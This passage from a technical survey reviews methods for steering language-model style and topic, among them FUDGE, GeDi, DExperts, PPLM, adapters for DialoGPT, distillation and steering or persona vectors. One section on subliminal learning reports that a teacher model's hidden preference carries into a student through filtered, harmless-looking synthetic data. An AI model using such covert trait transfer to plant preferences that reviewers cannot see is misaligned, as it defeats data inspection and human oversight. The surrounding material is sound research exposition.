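For FUDGE, Yang and Klein trained a classifier on every prefix of each labelled text, giving each prefix the label of the whole text. A formal sentence of twenty tokens therefore supplies twenty training examples, and the classifier learns to predict the label of a finished text from its beginning. While the base model writes, the classifier scores only the base model's 200 most probable next tokens, because scoring the whole vocabulary would take too long.

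The labelled text can differ from the text that the base model writes. Yang and Klein made Spanish-to-English translations slightly more formal with a classifier trained only on English sentences about entertainment and music. The translations' average formality score, measured by an independent classifier, rose from 0.45 to 0.51, and the translations stayed as close to the reference versions as before, or slightly closer.

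Yang and Klein's method, FUDGE, needs no labelled text to control topic. They had GPT-2 write 10 million passages and trained a classifier to predict whether a given word would appear later in a passage. A developer then describes a topic with a list of words. In one passage about space, "a mysterious ship" is on its way to "Earth", and only "Earth" was on the list. Giving the listed words a fixed bonus instead often made GPT-2 repeat them. In a direct comparison, people judged 75% of FUDGE's passages to be on topic, compared with 49% of those written with the fixed bonus. They rated fluency at 4.21 out of 5 for FUDGE and 2.50 for the fixed bonus.

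Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a way to score the whole vocabulary at once. They trained a small language model with control codes, for example on film reviews marked positive or negative. At each step this model runs twice, once with the wanted code and once with the opposite one. Let P⁺ and P⁻ be the probabilities it gives to the text so far plus a candidate word. If the two codes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

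p(a | text) = P⁺ / (P⁺ + P⁻)

Krause and colleagues take the probability that the text has the desired attribute, adjust it for the length of the text, raise it to a power above 1 and multiply it by the large model's probability for the next word. They also remove some of the candidate words that fit the attribute worst.

Comparing the two codes cancels out what they have in common. Suppose "cinematic" has a probability of 0.04 as the first word of a text under both codes. Its score is 0.5, so it gets no advantage over other neutral words. If "delightful" has a probability of 0.03 under the positive code and 0.005 under the negative one, its score is 0.86. When the small model continued passages from books by itself with the positive code, people thought 61% of the results resembled film reviews, compared with 2% when it guided GPT-2.

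To control topic, Krause and colleagues trained the small model on news articles in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They then replaced the category label with words the model had never seen as labels, such as "space" and "climate". This worked well after short, neutral openings but less well after longer ones. A dialogue history is usually long and already has a topic, so the method may be less reliable in conversation.

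Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained two separate helpers, an "expert" on text with the attribute and an "anti-expert" on text with its opposite. The new probability is

p(w) ∝ p_base(w) × [p_expert(w) / p_anti(w)]^α

The word with probability 0.02 in the dialogue model and 0.20 in the polite one might have probability 0.05 in a rude model. With α = 1, its probability would then quadruple to 0.08 before rescaling. The probability of the irrelevant word would also quadruple, but only from 0.0001 in the dialogue model to 0.0004, whereas averaging gave it 0.06. As a further safeguard, the program considers only words to which the base model gives a fairly high probability.

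The helpers need little data. Liu and colleagues trained them on 4,963 positive and 4,650 negative film reviews, and training each helper took about half a minute in the smallest version. After neutral openings, the largest version raised the share of positive continuations from 50% to 94%. After openings that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, 36% of its continuations were positive. For toxic language, training each helper on about 650 comments was enough to reduce toxicity to roughly GeDi's level.

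A developer who has only bad examples can use the base model as the expert. This still reduced toxicity considerably, but it worked poorly for making text positive. Only 4% of continuations were positive after the negative openings, so avoiding one style does not necessarily produce its opposite.

### The cost per word

Liu and colleagues timed several methods on the same graphics card, using a 774-million-weight version of GPT-2 to generate continuations of up to 20 tokens.

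| Method | Seconds per continuation | Compared with GPT-2 alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.094 | 1 |
| DExperts, small helpers | 0.186 | 2.0 |
| GeDi | 0.276 | 2.9 |
| DExperts, large helpers | 0.334 | 3.6 |
| PPLM | 25.39 | 270 |

The helper models add proportionally less computation as the base model grows, because they can stay small. When Krause and colleagues used GeDi with the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2, the time per token rose by only 58%, from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds.

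FUDGE was not in that comparison, but Shin, Kim and Ko (2025) timed it in *ECO Decoding* at 3.1 milliseconds per token on the smallest DialoGPT. Director, a 2022 method, took 1.1 milliseconds. It adds an output layer to the base model that scores every word for the attribute in a single pass, so it doesn't have to run a classifier on each candidate.

### Newer versions

Most of the tests above used passages of prose. Shin and colleagues tested dialogue, using replies from DailyDialog labelled for emotion and for purpose, such as asking or informing. They argue that a fixed weight is too strong at some words and too weak at others. After "I'm looking forward", the next word is almost certainly "to", and pushing for a happier word only damages the grammar.

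At each step, their program measures the entropy of the two sets of probabilities, which is how evenly each set is spread over the candidate words. It then raises each set to the power 1 + 1/(1 + entropy). A set that strongly favours one word has an entropy near 0 and gets a power near 2, while an evenly spread set gets a power closer to 1, so the more concentrated set counts for more.

This raised FUDGE's accuracy for emotion on the smallest DialoGPT from 77.0% to 81.0%, and Director's from 79.9% to 82.8%, with the overall strength tuned so that grammar scores matched those of the uncontrolled model. It added at most 1.5% to the time per token. On Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, Director improved only from 75.4% to 75.7%, which was below the 76.3% achieved by simply asking for the emotion in the prompt.

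An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, returned to scoring single words, with no helper model. They count how often each token occurs in polite text and in other text, and compare the odds. They divide the difference by its standard error so that tokens seen only a few times don't score highly. At each step, the program takes the model's most probable candidates and adds a fixed amount to the logits of the highest-scoring ones. Logits are the raw numbers that the model turns into probabilities. In their reading-level test, the best amount was 1.5, which multiplies a token's odds by about 4.5 relative to tokens left unchanged.

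The politeness counts came from labelled Wikipedia requests. With Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), GPT-4o judged that 77% of the method's texts had the requested level of politeness, compared with 57% for written instructions and 69% for DExperts. The method's texts were less predictable than those from instructions, with a perplexity of 25.9 against 18.6. An and colleagues used Llama models without instruction tuning, which puts written instructions at a disadvantage, so the result is little evidence of how the method compares with instructions on a chat assistant.

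*Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that word counts worked much less well. Ahmed counted which words follow which in *Don Quixote*, news headlines and scientific abstracts, then used the counts to adjust the next-word odds of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. Only the *Don Quixote* counts at a strength of 0.1 improved the style. Strong settings produced repetitive or incoherent text. Asking for the style of Cervantes in the prompt brought the text much closer to the book.

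The formula may explain part of this failure. It adds the logarithm of a word's probability in the style text to the word's logit, but only if the word is in the table of counts. That logarithm is never positive, so the adjustment lowers the logits of words typical of the style and leaves all others unchanged. The model did use fewer words from the style texts as the strength of the adjustment increased. An and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two kinds of text and adding a positive amount to the logits of the words they favour.

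### Access to the probabilities

All these methods need access to the model's next-word probabilities and a way to choose the word after adjusting them. Director also needs the base model's internal activations, which its extra layer takes as input. GeDi and FUDGE need only the output probabilities, but their helper must divide text into the same tokens as the base model. A developer can therefore reuse a helper with a larger model from the same family, but may have to retrain it for a model from another company.

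These methods can work with only a partial list of probabilities. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, so Liu and colleagues adjusted those and ignored the rest. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to 11%, about the same as with GPT-2. A short list limits control more when the wanted style is unusual, since a suitable word may not be on it. A developer can't use any of these methods with a chat service that returns only finished text.

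## PPLM: steering a frozen dialogue model with a classifier's gradient

Weighted decoding adjusts the next-word probabilities after the model has computed them. The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), which Dathathri and colleagues built on GPT-2, instead adjusts the activations from which the model computes those probabilities. This can make many related words more likely at once, including words that nobody listed. But the developer needs access to the model's internals, and generating each word takes far more computation.

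### How PPLM produces one word

GPT-2 and DialoGPT are transformers. Each layer of a transformer computes two lists of numbers for every token in the conversation, a key and a value. The program stores these in a cache, H, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. To predict the next word, the model compares the current position with the stored keys, and the closer a key matches, the more its value contributes to the calculation. The medium-sized DialoGPT has 24 layers, with 1,024 numbers in each key and each value, so its cache holds about 49,000 numbers per token, or about two million for a history of 40 tokens.

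Everything the model takes from earlier tokens passes through this cache, so PPLM adds a correction, ΔH, to the cache and leaves the rest of the network alone. The correction starts at zero. In a forward pass, the model computes its next-word probabilities as usual, and an attribute model estimates p(a | H + ΔH), the probability that the text has the wanted attribute. A backward pass then computes the gradient g. For every number in the cache, the gradient gives the change in log p(a | H + ΔH) that a small increase in that number would cause. The program moves the correction in that direction:

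ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

The step size α controls the strength of the steering, and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. With γ = 1, every step has length α, so the gradient determines only the step's direction. Dathathri and colleagues repeated the update 3 to 10 times for each word.

Left unchecked, these steps soon reach activations that the classifier scores highly but that produce nonsense, much as a reward model can reward gibberish. PPLM limits this in two ways. While it computes the correction, it also lowers the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-word probabilities. After the last update, it runs the model once more with the corrected cache to get new probabilities p̃, and blends them with the original probabilities p:

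p_final(w) ∝ p̃(w)^0.9 × p(w)^0.1

Exponents on p̃ between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. If the steering raises an irrelevant word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.20 and a suitable word's from 0.10 to 0.20, blending with an exponent of 0.9 gives them 0.09 and 0.19 respectively, before rescaling. The blend limits the steering mildly, with the strongest effect on words that the original model would hardly ever have used.

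The program samples a word from the ten most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next word. The classifier's gradient and the pull towards the original model correspond to the two factors of Bayes' rule, p(a | x, y) and p(y | x) respectively.

### A word list or a one-layer classifier

The simplest attribute model is a bag of words, meaning a list of words on a topic. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that the model gives to the listed words as the next word:

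log p(a | x) = log (p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(wₖ))

Steering with a word list requires no training or labelled text. Dathathri and colleagues made word lists for seven topics, including science, politics and religion. In one science passage, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first listed word. Changing the activations to make "laws" more likely also tends to favour other words that occur in similar passages, whereas a fixed bonus for the listed words has no such effect. In a direct comparison, people judged 47.8% of PPLM's passages to be on topic, against 35.7% with a bonus.

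For attributes that a word list can't capture, PPLM uses a single-layer classifier. The classifier averages the activations from the model's last layer over the text so far and multiplies the average by a set of learned weights. It should also account for the next word, but the program hasn't chosen that word yet, and a gradient can't pass through a random choice. Dathathri and colleagues therefore fed the model an average of all the words' embeddings, weighted by each word's probability, as if it were the next word.

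The table shows how often people judged a passage to match the requested attribute. "Best of several" refers to the selection by attribute score described earlier.

| Method | Topic | Sentiment | Fluency in the sentiment test (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| PPLM | 46.9% | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| PPLM, best of several | 51.7% | 73.7% | 3.29 |

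For topics, most of the improvement came from steering. For sentiment, steering alone did no better than selection alone and made the text less fluent, but the two together did much better than either. The sentiment classifier was trained on film reviews, yet its gradient was useful for passages on very different subjects, which began with phrases such as "The potato" and "The country".

Steering too strongly with a word list leads to repetition, because repeating a listed word is an easy way to raise the list's total probability. For a passage about potatoes steered towards science, step sizes up to 0.04 gave readable text. At 0.05 the second sentence broke down into repetitions of "experiment", and at 0.1 the repetition began after a few words. Dathathri and colleagues reduced the problem by changing only the keys and values of the last five tokens, or by stopping the updates after 20 words.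 The right strength also depends on the opening. Unlikely pairs, such as the opening "The chicken" with the topic of the military, needed two or three times the usual step size.

### PPLM in conversation

A dialogue history constrains the generated text far more than a two-word prompt about a chicken does. Madotto and colleagues tested whether PPLM could still steer the medium-sized DialoGPT (345 million weights). They trained three one-layer classifiers to cover six attributes.

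| Attributes | Labelled text | Training examples | F1 on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, negative | Film reviews | 318,582 | 47.0 |
| Question | Single sentences from DailyDialog | 92,650 | 80.0 |
| Business, sport, science and technology | News articles | 120,000 | 90.7 |

F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls if the classifier misses examples or flags too many. The sentiment score is low, but the classifier had to separate five grades of sentiment, and the best published system at the time reached only 55.5.

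PPLM needs no labelled pairs of a dialogue history and a reply. Madotto and colleagues make the broader claim that it needs no dialogue-specific data. The film reviews and the news fit that description, but the labelled sentences from DailyDialog are dialogue, even without the surrounding turns. This makes little difference for questions, since a search for question marks would have supplied similar labels.

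The method needs dialogue histories to reply to, but these don't have to be labelled. Madotto and colleagues took about 1,100 two-turn extracts from 100 conversations between people. For each extract, they generated ten candidate replies and kept the one that the attribute classifier scored highest. They did the same for every method they compared, including DialoGPT without steering, so their results show how much steering adds beyond choosing the best of ten replies.

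Steering the replies took many more updates than Dathathri and colleagues had used. The supplement to Madotto and colleagues' paper lists 75 updates per word for five of the attributes and 25 for the positive style. Each update requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, so steering this way is too slow for a live conversation.

### Training an adapter on the steered replies

To avoid that cost, Madotto and colleagues ran PPLM in advance and trained a small module to imitate the result. An adapter sits after each layer of the frozen model. If o is the layer's output for a token, the adapter computes

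Adapter(o) = o + ReLU(LN(o) · Wᴱ) · Wᴰ

LN rescales the numbers to a standard range. The matrix Wᴱ compresses the 1,024 numbers to 100, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and Wᴰ expands the 100 back to 1,024. Because the formula adds the result to o, an adapter whose Wᴰ contains only zeros leaves the model unchanged, and training only has to learn what to add to o. The adapters for one attribute have about 5 million weights, or 1.5% of DialoGPT's total.

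For each attribute, the adapter was trained on PPLM's replies to 80% of the histories, fewer than 900 replies, and tested on the remaining histories, about 200. Training raised the probability of each steered reply given its history, as in ordinary fine-tuning, but changed only the adapter. A KL penalty discouraged large departures from DialoGPT.

The method effectively transferred labels from film reviews to dialogue. A classifier trained on the reviews steered DialoGPT's replies, and those replies formed a synthetic set of dialogues in the wanted style. In his thesis, Madotto calls the last step distillation, the usual term for training one model on another's output.

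### How well it worked

Separate classifiers scored the test replies. The sentiment classifier was trained on Amazon reviews, and the topic classifier on news articles that were not in the steering classifier's training data. The table gives the percentage of replies with the target attribute, followed by two measures of the text.

| Measure | Human replies | DialoGPT | Weighted decoding | PPLM | Adapter |
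|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 45.3 | 65.7 | 58.2 | 75.1 | 93.0 |
| Negative | 11.0 | 19.4 | 28.9 | 39.8 | 73.1 |
| Business | 3.0 | 17.4 | 19.4 | 47.3 | 68.7 |
| Sport | 6.0 | 27.9 | 36.8 | 59.2 | 83.1 |
| Science and technology | 91.0 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Perplexity | 49.3 | 39.6 | 53.0 | 45.9 | 41.6 |
| Distinct words | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Madotto and colleagues also report an overall attribute score of 32.9 for DialoGPT, 34.5 for weighted decoding, 49.5 for PPLM and 70.0 for the adapters. These figures are lower than the averages of the five rows above, which are 62.9 for PPLM and 83.4 for the adapters, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The order is the same either way. (The paper's main table gives PPLM 51.7 for the negative style. According to the supplement, that number came from a different, rule-based scorer.)

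We can learn very little from the science and technology row. Madotto and colleagues suggest that DialoGPT scores highly because people on Reddit often discuss technology. But the human replies, which didn't come from Reddit, also score 91.0. A classifier trained on four kinds of news probably puts most small talk in this category because small talk fits the other three even less well.

Human annotators confirmed the ranking on attributes. Madotto and colleagues collected 4,200 judgments, in which annotators saw two replies to the same dialogue history and could choose one, both or neither. When asked which reply had the attribute, they chose only the adapter's reply in 38.6% of comparisons with PPLM, and only PPLM's in 5.7%. PPLM beat unsteered DialoGPT by 37.1% to 7.1%, though in 39.0% of cases they judged that neither reply had the attribute. The only difference that was not statistically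 significant was between weighted decoding and unsteered DialoGPT.

The methods did not differ significantly in how human their replies seemed. This is limited evidence that they are equally humanlike, because annotators mostly answered "both": in 77.1% of comparisons between the adapter and PPLM, and in more than 60% even when a person had written one of the replies. Annotators who can barely tell DialoGPT from a person would also miss moderate differences between two versions of DialoGPT.

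Surprisingly, the adapters outscored the replies they had learned from. PPLM computes a new correction for every word, and its blending step pulls each word back towards the original model. An adapter learns what hundreds of steered replies have in common, largely the vocabulary of the attribute, and can apply it everywhere. The drop in distinct words from 0.24 to 0.17 fits this explanation. Repeated, familiar words are also easy to predict, so the adapters' low perplexity may partly reflect their lack of variety.

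The adapters were much faster. Madotto and colleagues report 148.5 seconds per token for PPLM and 0.123 for an adapter on the same graphics card, a ratio of about 1,200, and the thesis repeats both numbers with the same unit. At that rate, a 30-token reply would take PPLM 74 minutes. Liu and colleagues measured about 1.3 seconds per token for PPLM on a larger model. If they used between 3 and 10 updates per token, 75 updates would take roughly 10 to 30 seconds. The figure of 148.5 seconds may therefore cover more than one token, perhaps a whole reply. The code that Madotto and colleagues released generates ten candidates of 30 tokens each. PPLM is slower whichever unit is right, because it needs up to 75 forward and backward passes for every token, while the adapter adds a little arithmetic to a single forward pass.

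### Why some replies resisted steering

Madotto and colleagues read 200 of the adapters' replies to find out what went wrong, and the cause was often the dialogue history. When someone asked how the day was going, the science and technology adapter answered naturally that it had been working, studying and gaming, and that it loved computer science. When the conversation was about rain and food trucks, the same adapter gave an unrelated reply about using a laptop and playing video games. When asked whether it was raining, the sport adapter replied that the track was dry but the racing was still rough.

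These replies are on topic, so a topic classifier would probably accept them. None of the automatic measures directly tests whether a reply answers the previous turn, though perplexity may rise when it doesn't. The training data has the same weakness, because the program chose each PPLM reply by its attribute score alone.

The adapters also relied on a small set of words. Negative replies often contained "horrible", "terrible" or "worst", and positive ones "beautiful", "happy" or "wonderful". One negative reply about an awful day ended by calling it "so, so, so, so horrible". When someone was looking forward to a hike with friends, the negative adapter's reply began with DialoGPT's usual friendliness, calling the hike a really good idea, then abruptly ended with insults about trash.

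Business was difficult for a different reason. The business adapter's typical words included "car", "store" and "grocery", which are common in all sorts of conversations, so a reply can use them and still not sound like business. Words such as "football" and "hockey" mark their topic more clearly because they seldom occur outside sport. In one case, after an exchange of greetings, the business adapter produced a question about the other person's favourite brand of hair conditioner.

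Without steering, DialoGPT's replies were far more often positive than negative, probably because its developers had removed offensive comments from the training data. This bias also made it harder to steer the model toward negative replies. Madotto and colleagues varied the step size and the number of updates, and found that fewer settings produced fluent negative replies than fluent positive ones. When they steered toward negative replies, a few small updates left the reply friendly, while many large ones made it incoherent.

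### Many adapters on one model

Since the base model stays frozen, a developer can add an adapter without affecting those already trained. In *The Adapter-Bot*, Madotto, Lin and colleagues (2020) used adapters to give a single DialoGPT many skills. They trained one adapter for each of eleven styles and topics, using about 1,000 replies generated with PPLM per adapter. The eleven were the six attributes above and five emotions: anger, fear, surprise, joy and sadness. They trained other adapters on existing dialogue collections to show empathy, chat about a persona, use facts from Wikipedia or give the weather.

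These adapters were twice as wide as the earlier ones, with 9.83 million weights each. Eleven of them together have about 108 million weights, whereas eleven fine-tuned copies of DialoGPT would have 3.8 billion.

The user can pick an adapter, or a classifier can pick one from the dialogue history. A classifier is better suited to picking an adapter for a question about the weather than to picking one for a style. PPLM's replies in different styles answered the same sort of open-ended remarks, so the history gives little indication of whether the next reply should be angry or joyful, and someone still has to choose.

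Madotto's thesis tests a way to choose an adapter without a separate classifier, in systems for tasks such as booking hotels and taxis. The system measures the perplexity of the user's request under each adapter and uses the adapter with the lowest perplexity. For example, the adapter trained on hotel dialogues best predicts a request for a hotel. This again works more readily for topics than for styles, because a polite reply may follow a rude message.

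### Distilling steered text today

Developers still train small modules on text from a steered model, but they seldom need PPLM to produce that text. When Maiya and colleagues trained their eleven characters, a larger model generated the examples by following written statements. Their modules are LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. LoRA learns two narrow matrices and adds their product to one of the model's existing weight matrices. Developers can do this addition once, before deployment, so the model runs no slower than the original.

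They also tested whether the training had changed more than vocabulary. They gave each model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. GLM 4.5 Air again acted as judge, deciding which trait each reply showed, so the same risk of circularity applies. From 25,000 replies, the researchers ranked the traits by how often each model favoured them. The average correlation between the three base models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the same characters. The modules had given different models similar preferences, including between traits that the written statements don't mention.

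Text from a steered model can also be used to train models other than dialogue models. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) examines steering as a way to generate training examples in languages such as Amharic, Maltese and Sundanese. In one set of sentiment detection tests, steering improved the F1 score by an average of only about one point over prompting with a few examples. The improvement was statistically significant in 11 of 66 combinations of language, model and layer. Steering therefore does not guarantee better training data, especially when a prompt already works.

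In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher model by adding a fixed direction to its activations, for example one that made it write like a pirate, like Shakespeare or more concisely. They then trained a LoRA adapter for another copy of the same model on the teacher's output. The adapter shifted the copy's activations in nearly the same direction. The better a direction worked when added to the original model, the more strongly the trained copy showed the trait.

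The trait doesn't have to be visible in the text. In another experiment, a teacher model told to love cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a filter removed anything that referred to cats. A copy of that model trained on 10,000 of these examples still came to prefer cats. Cancelling the copy's shift along the learned direction removed more than half of the effect. Traits that didn't respond to steering, such as a love of raccoons, didn't transfer in this way. The hidden transfer also depended on the teacher and student being the same model, because different models represent the same concept differently.

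This matters for anyone who filters synthetic dialogues by reading them, because replies that look harmless may pass on a preference that no reader can find. It may also help explain why fewer than 900 imperfect replies were enough to train Madotto and colleagues' adapters, which were added to the same DialoGPT model that had written the replies. But PPLM's correction changes from word to word, so a single direction is unlikely to be the full explanation.

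Recent modules for frozen models often resemble the adapters of 2020. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) steers each layer by replacing its output h with h + W₂φ(W₁h), where φ is a simple function such as ReLU. Madotto and colleagues used the same formula, apart from the rescaling step, but with a middle width of 100 instead of 8. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) trains similarly small modules on synthetic text. One kind adds a fixed direction to the activations but learns how strongly to add it at each token, so the strength can fall to zero where the text needs no change. That could help avoid replies like the one about the racetrack, in which the adapter forced its topic into a conversation about rain.

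*First-Order Steering* (2026) applies distillation in reverse, converting a trained change to the weights into directions to add to the activations. The paper reports better results than several existing steering methods, and a developer can combine attributes by adding their directions.

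## Steering vectors: adding a fixed direction to the model's activations

A steering vector is a fixed correction to the model's activations. The developer computes it once and adds it at every word, whereas PPLM computes a new correction for each word. Both methods leave the base model frozen, but steering needs no classifier or gradient calculations while the model writes a reply.

### Subtracting one average from another

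The developer collects two sets of texts, one with the attribute and one without it, and runs them through the model. A program records the activations at a chosen layer and averages them over each set. The steering vector v is the average for the texts with the attribute minus the average for the others. While the model writes, the program replaces that layer's activations h with

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α steers away from the attribute.

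Suppose a layer had only two activations. Two polite texts give (4, 5) and (6, 3), which average (5, 4). Two plain texts give (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average (1, 1). The steering vector is (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3). If the activations are (1, 2) when the model is about to write a word, steering with α = 0.5 changes them to (1 + 2, 2 + 1.5) = (3, 3.5).

Suppose the logit of "thanks" is half the first number. It rises by 1, which multiplies the word's odds by 2.7 relative to words whose logits stay the same. If the logit of "delicious" is half the second number, its odds are multiplied by 2.1. "Delicious" isn't a polite word, but perhaps the polite texts mentioned food more often than the plain ones. The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to politeness.

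A real model has thousands of activations in each layer, and later layers process the change before the model computes its logits. Developers usually steer a layer at or somewhat past the middle of the network, and find the best one by trial and error.

Steering adds almost no computation. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, it requires 4,096 additions per token at each steered layer, while the model itself performs billions of operations per token. PPLM needs several extra forward and backward passes for every token.

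### From pairs of words to style vectors

In 2022, Subramani and colleagues trained the earliest steering vectors, optimising each one until it made the model produce a particular sentence. In 2023, Turner and colleagues made steering vectors without training, by subtracting the model's activations for one prompt from those for an opposite prompt, such as "hate" from "love". This became known as activation addition. Contrastive activation addition, from Rimsky and colleagues, averages these differences over many pairs of examples and adds the result at every token.

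In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) used collections of text with style labels instead of pairs. To get the vector for a style, they subtracted the average activations for all the other styles from the average for that style. Recording the activations took at most 8 hours per collection, while training vectors with the older method took 100 to 150 hours and produced fewer than 500 usable ones per layer.

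They steered Alpaca-7B, an early open model that follows instructions, and scored its answers with sentiment and emotion classifiers. The vectors clearly changed the answers to 49 open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe a piece of artwork, but had almost no effect on the answers to 50 factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa.

The vector for positive sentiment came from Yelp restaurant reviews, and it also moved the model's responses towards food. When asked what a typical family's day was like in 1980, the steered model described a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a dinner with "a great variety of flavours".

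In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 towards six emotions and had 190 participants rate the strength of each emotion in the texts from 0 to 7. The labelled examples were Reddit comments.

| Emotion | Labelled comments | Rating without steering | Rating at strength 0.35 |
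|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 19,440 | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Surprise | 5,839 | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| Anger | 5,682 | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Sadness | 3,622 | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Disgust | 881 | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 814 | 0.85 | 4.80 |

The two emotions with the fewest examples changed most, and surprise did not respond, so a shortage of labels did not limit the method. The vectors differed in length, however, so the same strength may have changed the activations more for fear than for joy. Stronger steering also made the texts harder to understand. Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, and found that texts often became incoherent above 0.35. The joy rating had already peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30.

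### Vectors from a one-line description

For most attributes, a developer won't find even 814 labelled comments. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 in work with Anthropic, need only a description of the trait. A language model expands the description into instructions to show the trait, instructions to avoid it, and a set of questions. The model to be steered answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge model discards the answers that didn't follow the instructions. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two remaining groups.

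The original work focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each answer from 0 to 100, and its scores agreed well with human ratings. The method works only if the model can show the trait on request and does not refuse, because the examples come from its own answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training chat models, describes two further uses. A negative α can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. The vector can also be used to measure how strongly the activations express the trait, without changing them.

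To take such a measurement, we divide v by its length. In the example, (4, 3) has length 5, so dividing gives (0.8, 0.6). We then multiply each activation by the matching number and add the results. The average polite text scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, and the average plain one scores 1.4.

A developer can use these scores to check training data before fine-tuning, by scoring each reply in the data and the model's own reply to the same prompt. If the replies in the data score much higher on average, training on them will probably shift the model towards the trait, and the developer can inspect or remove the highest-scoring examples.

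Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, found that vectors often work poorly on tasks unlike the ones used to produce them. A vector derived from short questions and answers may therefore give inaccurate results when used to assess other kinds of training data.

### Which styles respond

Subbiah and colleagues made persona vectors for 36 writing styles in two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 5,000 of the model's own answers per style. They chose the strength that produced the style most strongly while keeping the average coherence score at 75 or above out of 100. Formal and informal tone, rhetorical questions, bullet points and step-by-step structure were among the styles that worked best in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and the third person were among those that worked worst. Steering adds the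 same vector at every token, which suits a formal tone better than rhyme, where the rhyming words come at the ends of lines.

They then used the same vectors to steer emails and summaries. Many styles became weaker, especially in summaries, though the tweet style became stronger. A different judge scored these texts on a different scale, so some of the change may come from the scoring.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It called a trait natural if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. Patience, gentleness and all nine traits related to carrying out tasks were natural in both models. Steering could noticeably strengthen 28 traits in Qwen and 18 in gpt-oss, and exaggeration was the most responsive in both. The scale overstates the contrast between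 natural and steerable traits, since a trait that already scores 95 can gain only 5 points. Gpt-oss-20b was also the judge, so it graded its own replies.

Finding the right layer and strength took longer than computing the vector. For Qwen, a search over five layers and six strengths took 9.6 hours per trait on one graphics card. Zeng and colleagues suggest scoring the model's unsteered answers first and skipping the search if the trait is natural. This shortcut gave the same label as the full search for 49 of the 53 traits in Qwen.

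*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports that a vector extracted early in pretraining still steers the finished chat model. The directions therefore seem to come mostly from ordinary text.

### When a vector pushes the wrong way

Steering vectors can work well on average and still fail on many individual inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measured the effect on each input separately and found that, for many behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. The tests were multiple-choice questions, and part of the variation came from the models' preference for particular answers, such as A over B. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis that reviews this work, behaviours that were hard to steer in one of the two models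 tended to be hard to steer in the other. This suggests that the failures depended more on the examples than on the models.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven types of prompt for producing the vectors. All seven worked on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs, and none was clearly best. Steering worked better when the differences between paired examples pointed the same way. In the example above, the two differences are (4, 4) and (4, 2), with a cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means exactly the same direction. If the differences point in many directions, their average represents none of them well, and a developer can check for this before steering.

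It also helps to make the two sets of texts alike in everything except the attribute. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) compared guarded and eager replies in the voice of the same character and found a single neuron in Qwen3.5-4B whose activation could be changed to make the character warmer or more distant. The increase in distance showed up in ratings by three models and in a blind human comparison, but the result covers only one character.

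When the texts can't be matched so closely, a program can try to remove the unwanted differences afterwards. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use texts for several attributes at once. For each attribute, they calculate a matrix S that records how the activations of its texts spread around the average for all attributes. They then compute

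A = S_target − r × (average S for the other attributes)

where r sets how heavily to penalise variation that the other attributes share. The directions in which A is largest (its leading eigenvectors) are the ones most specific to the target, and the method keeps only the part of v that lies along them. In the two-number example, if texts for other attributes also varied in how much they mentioned food, the method could reduce (4, 3) to (4, 0).

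To test this, they took about 90% of their examples from a single cluster of topics. The uncorrected vector lost 46% of its score, while the corrected one lost only 12%, even though the program had no topic labels. With ordinary examples, the corrected vectors beat six other steering methods on all three models and all four sets of tests. On one of those sets, 23 human raters ranked five of the methods in the same order as the judge model.

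### Setting the strength

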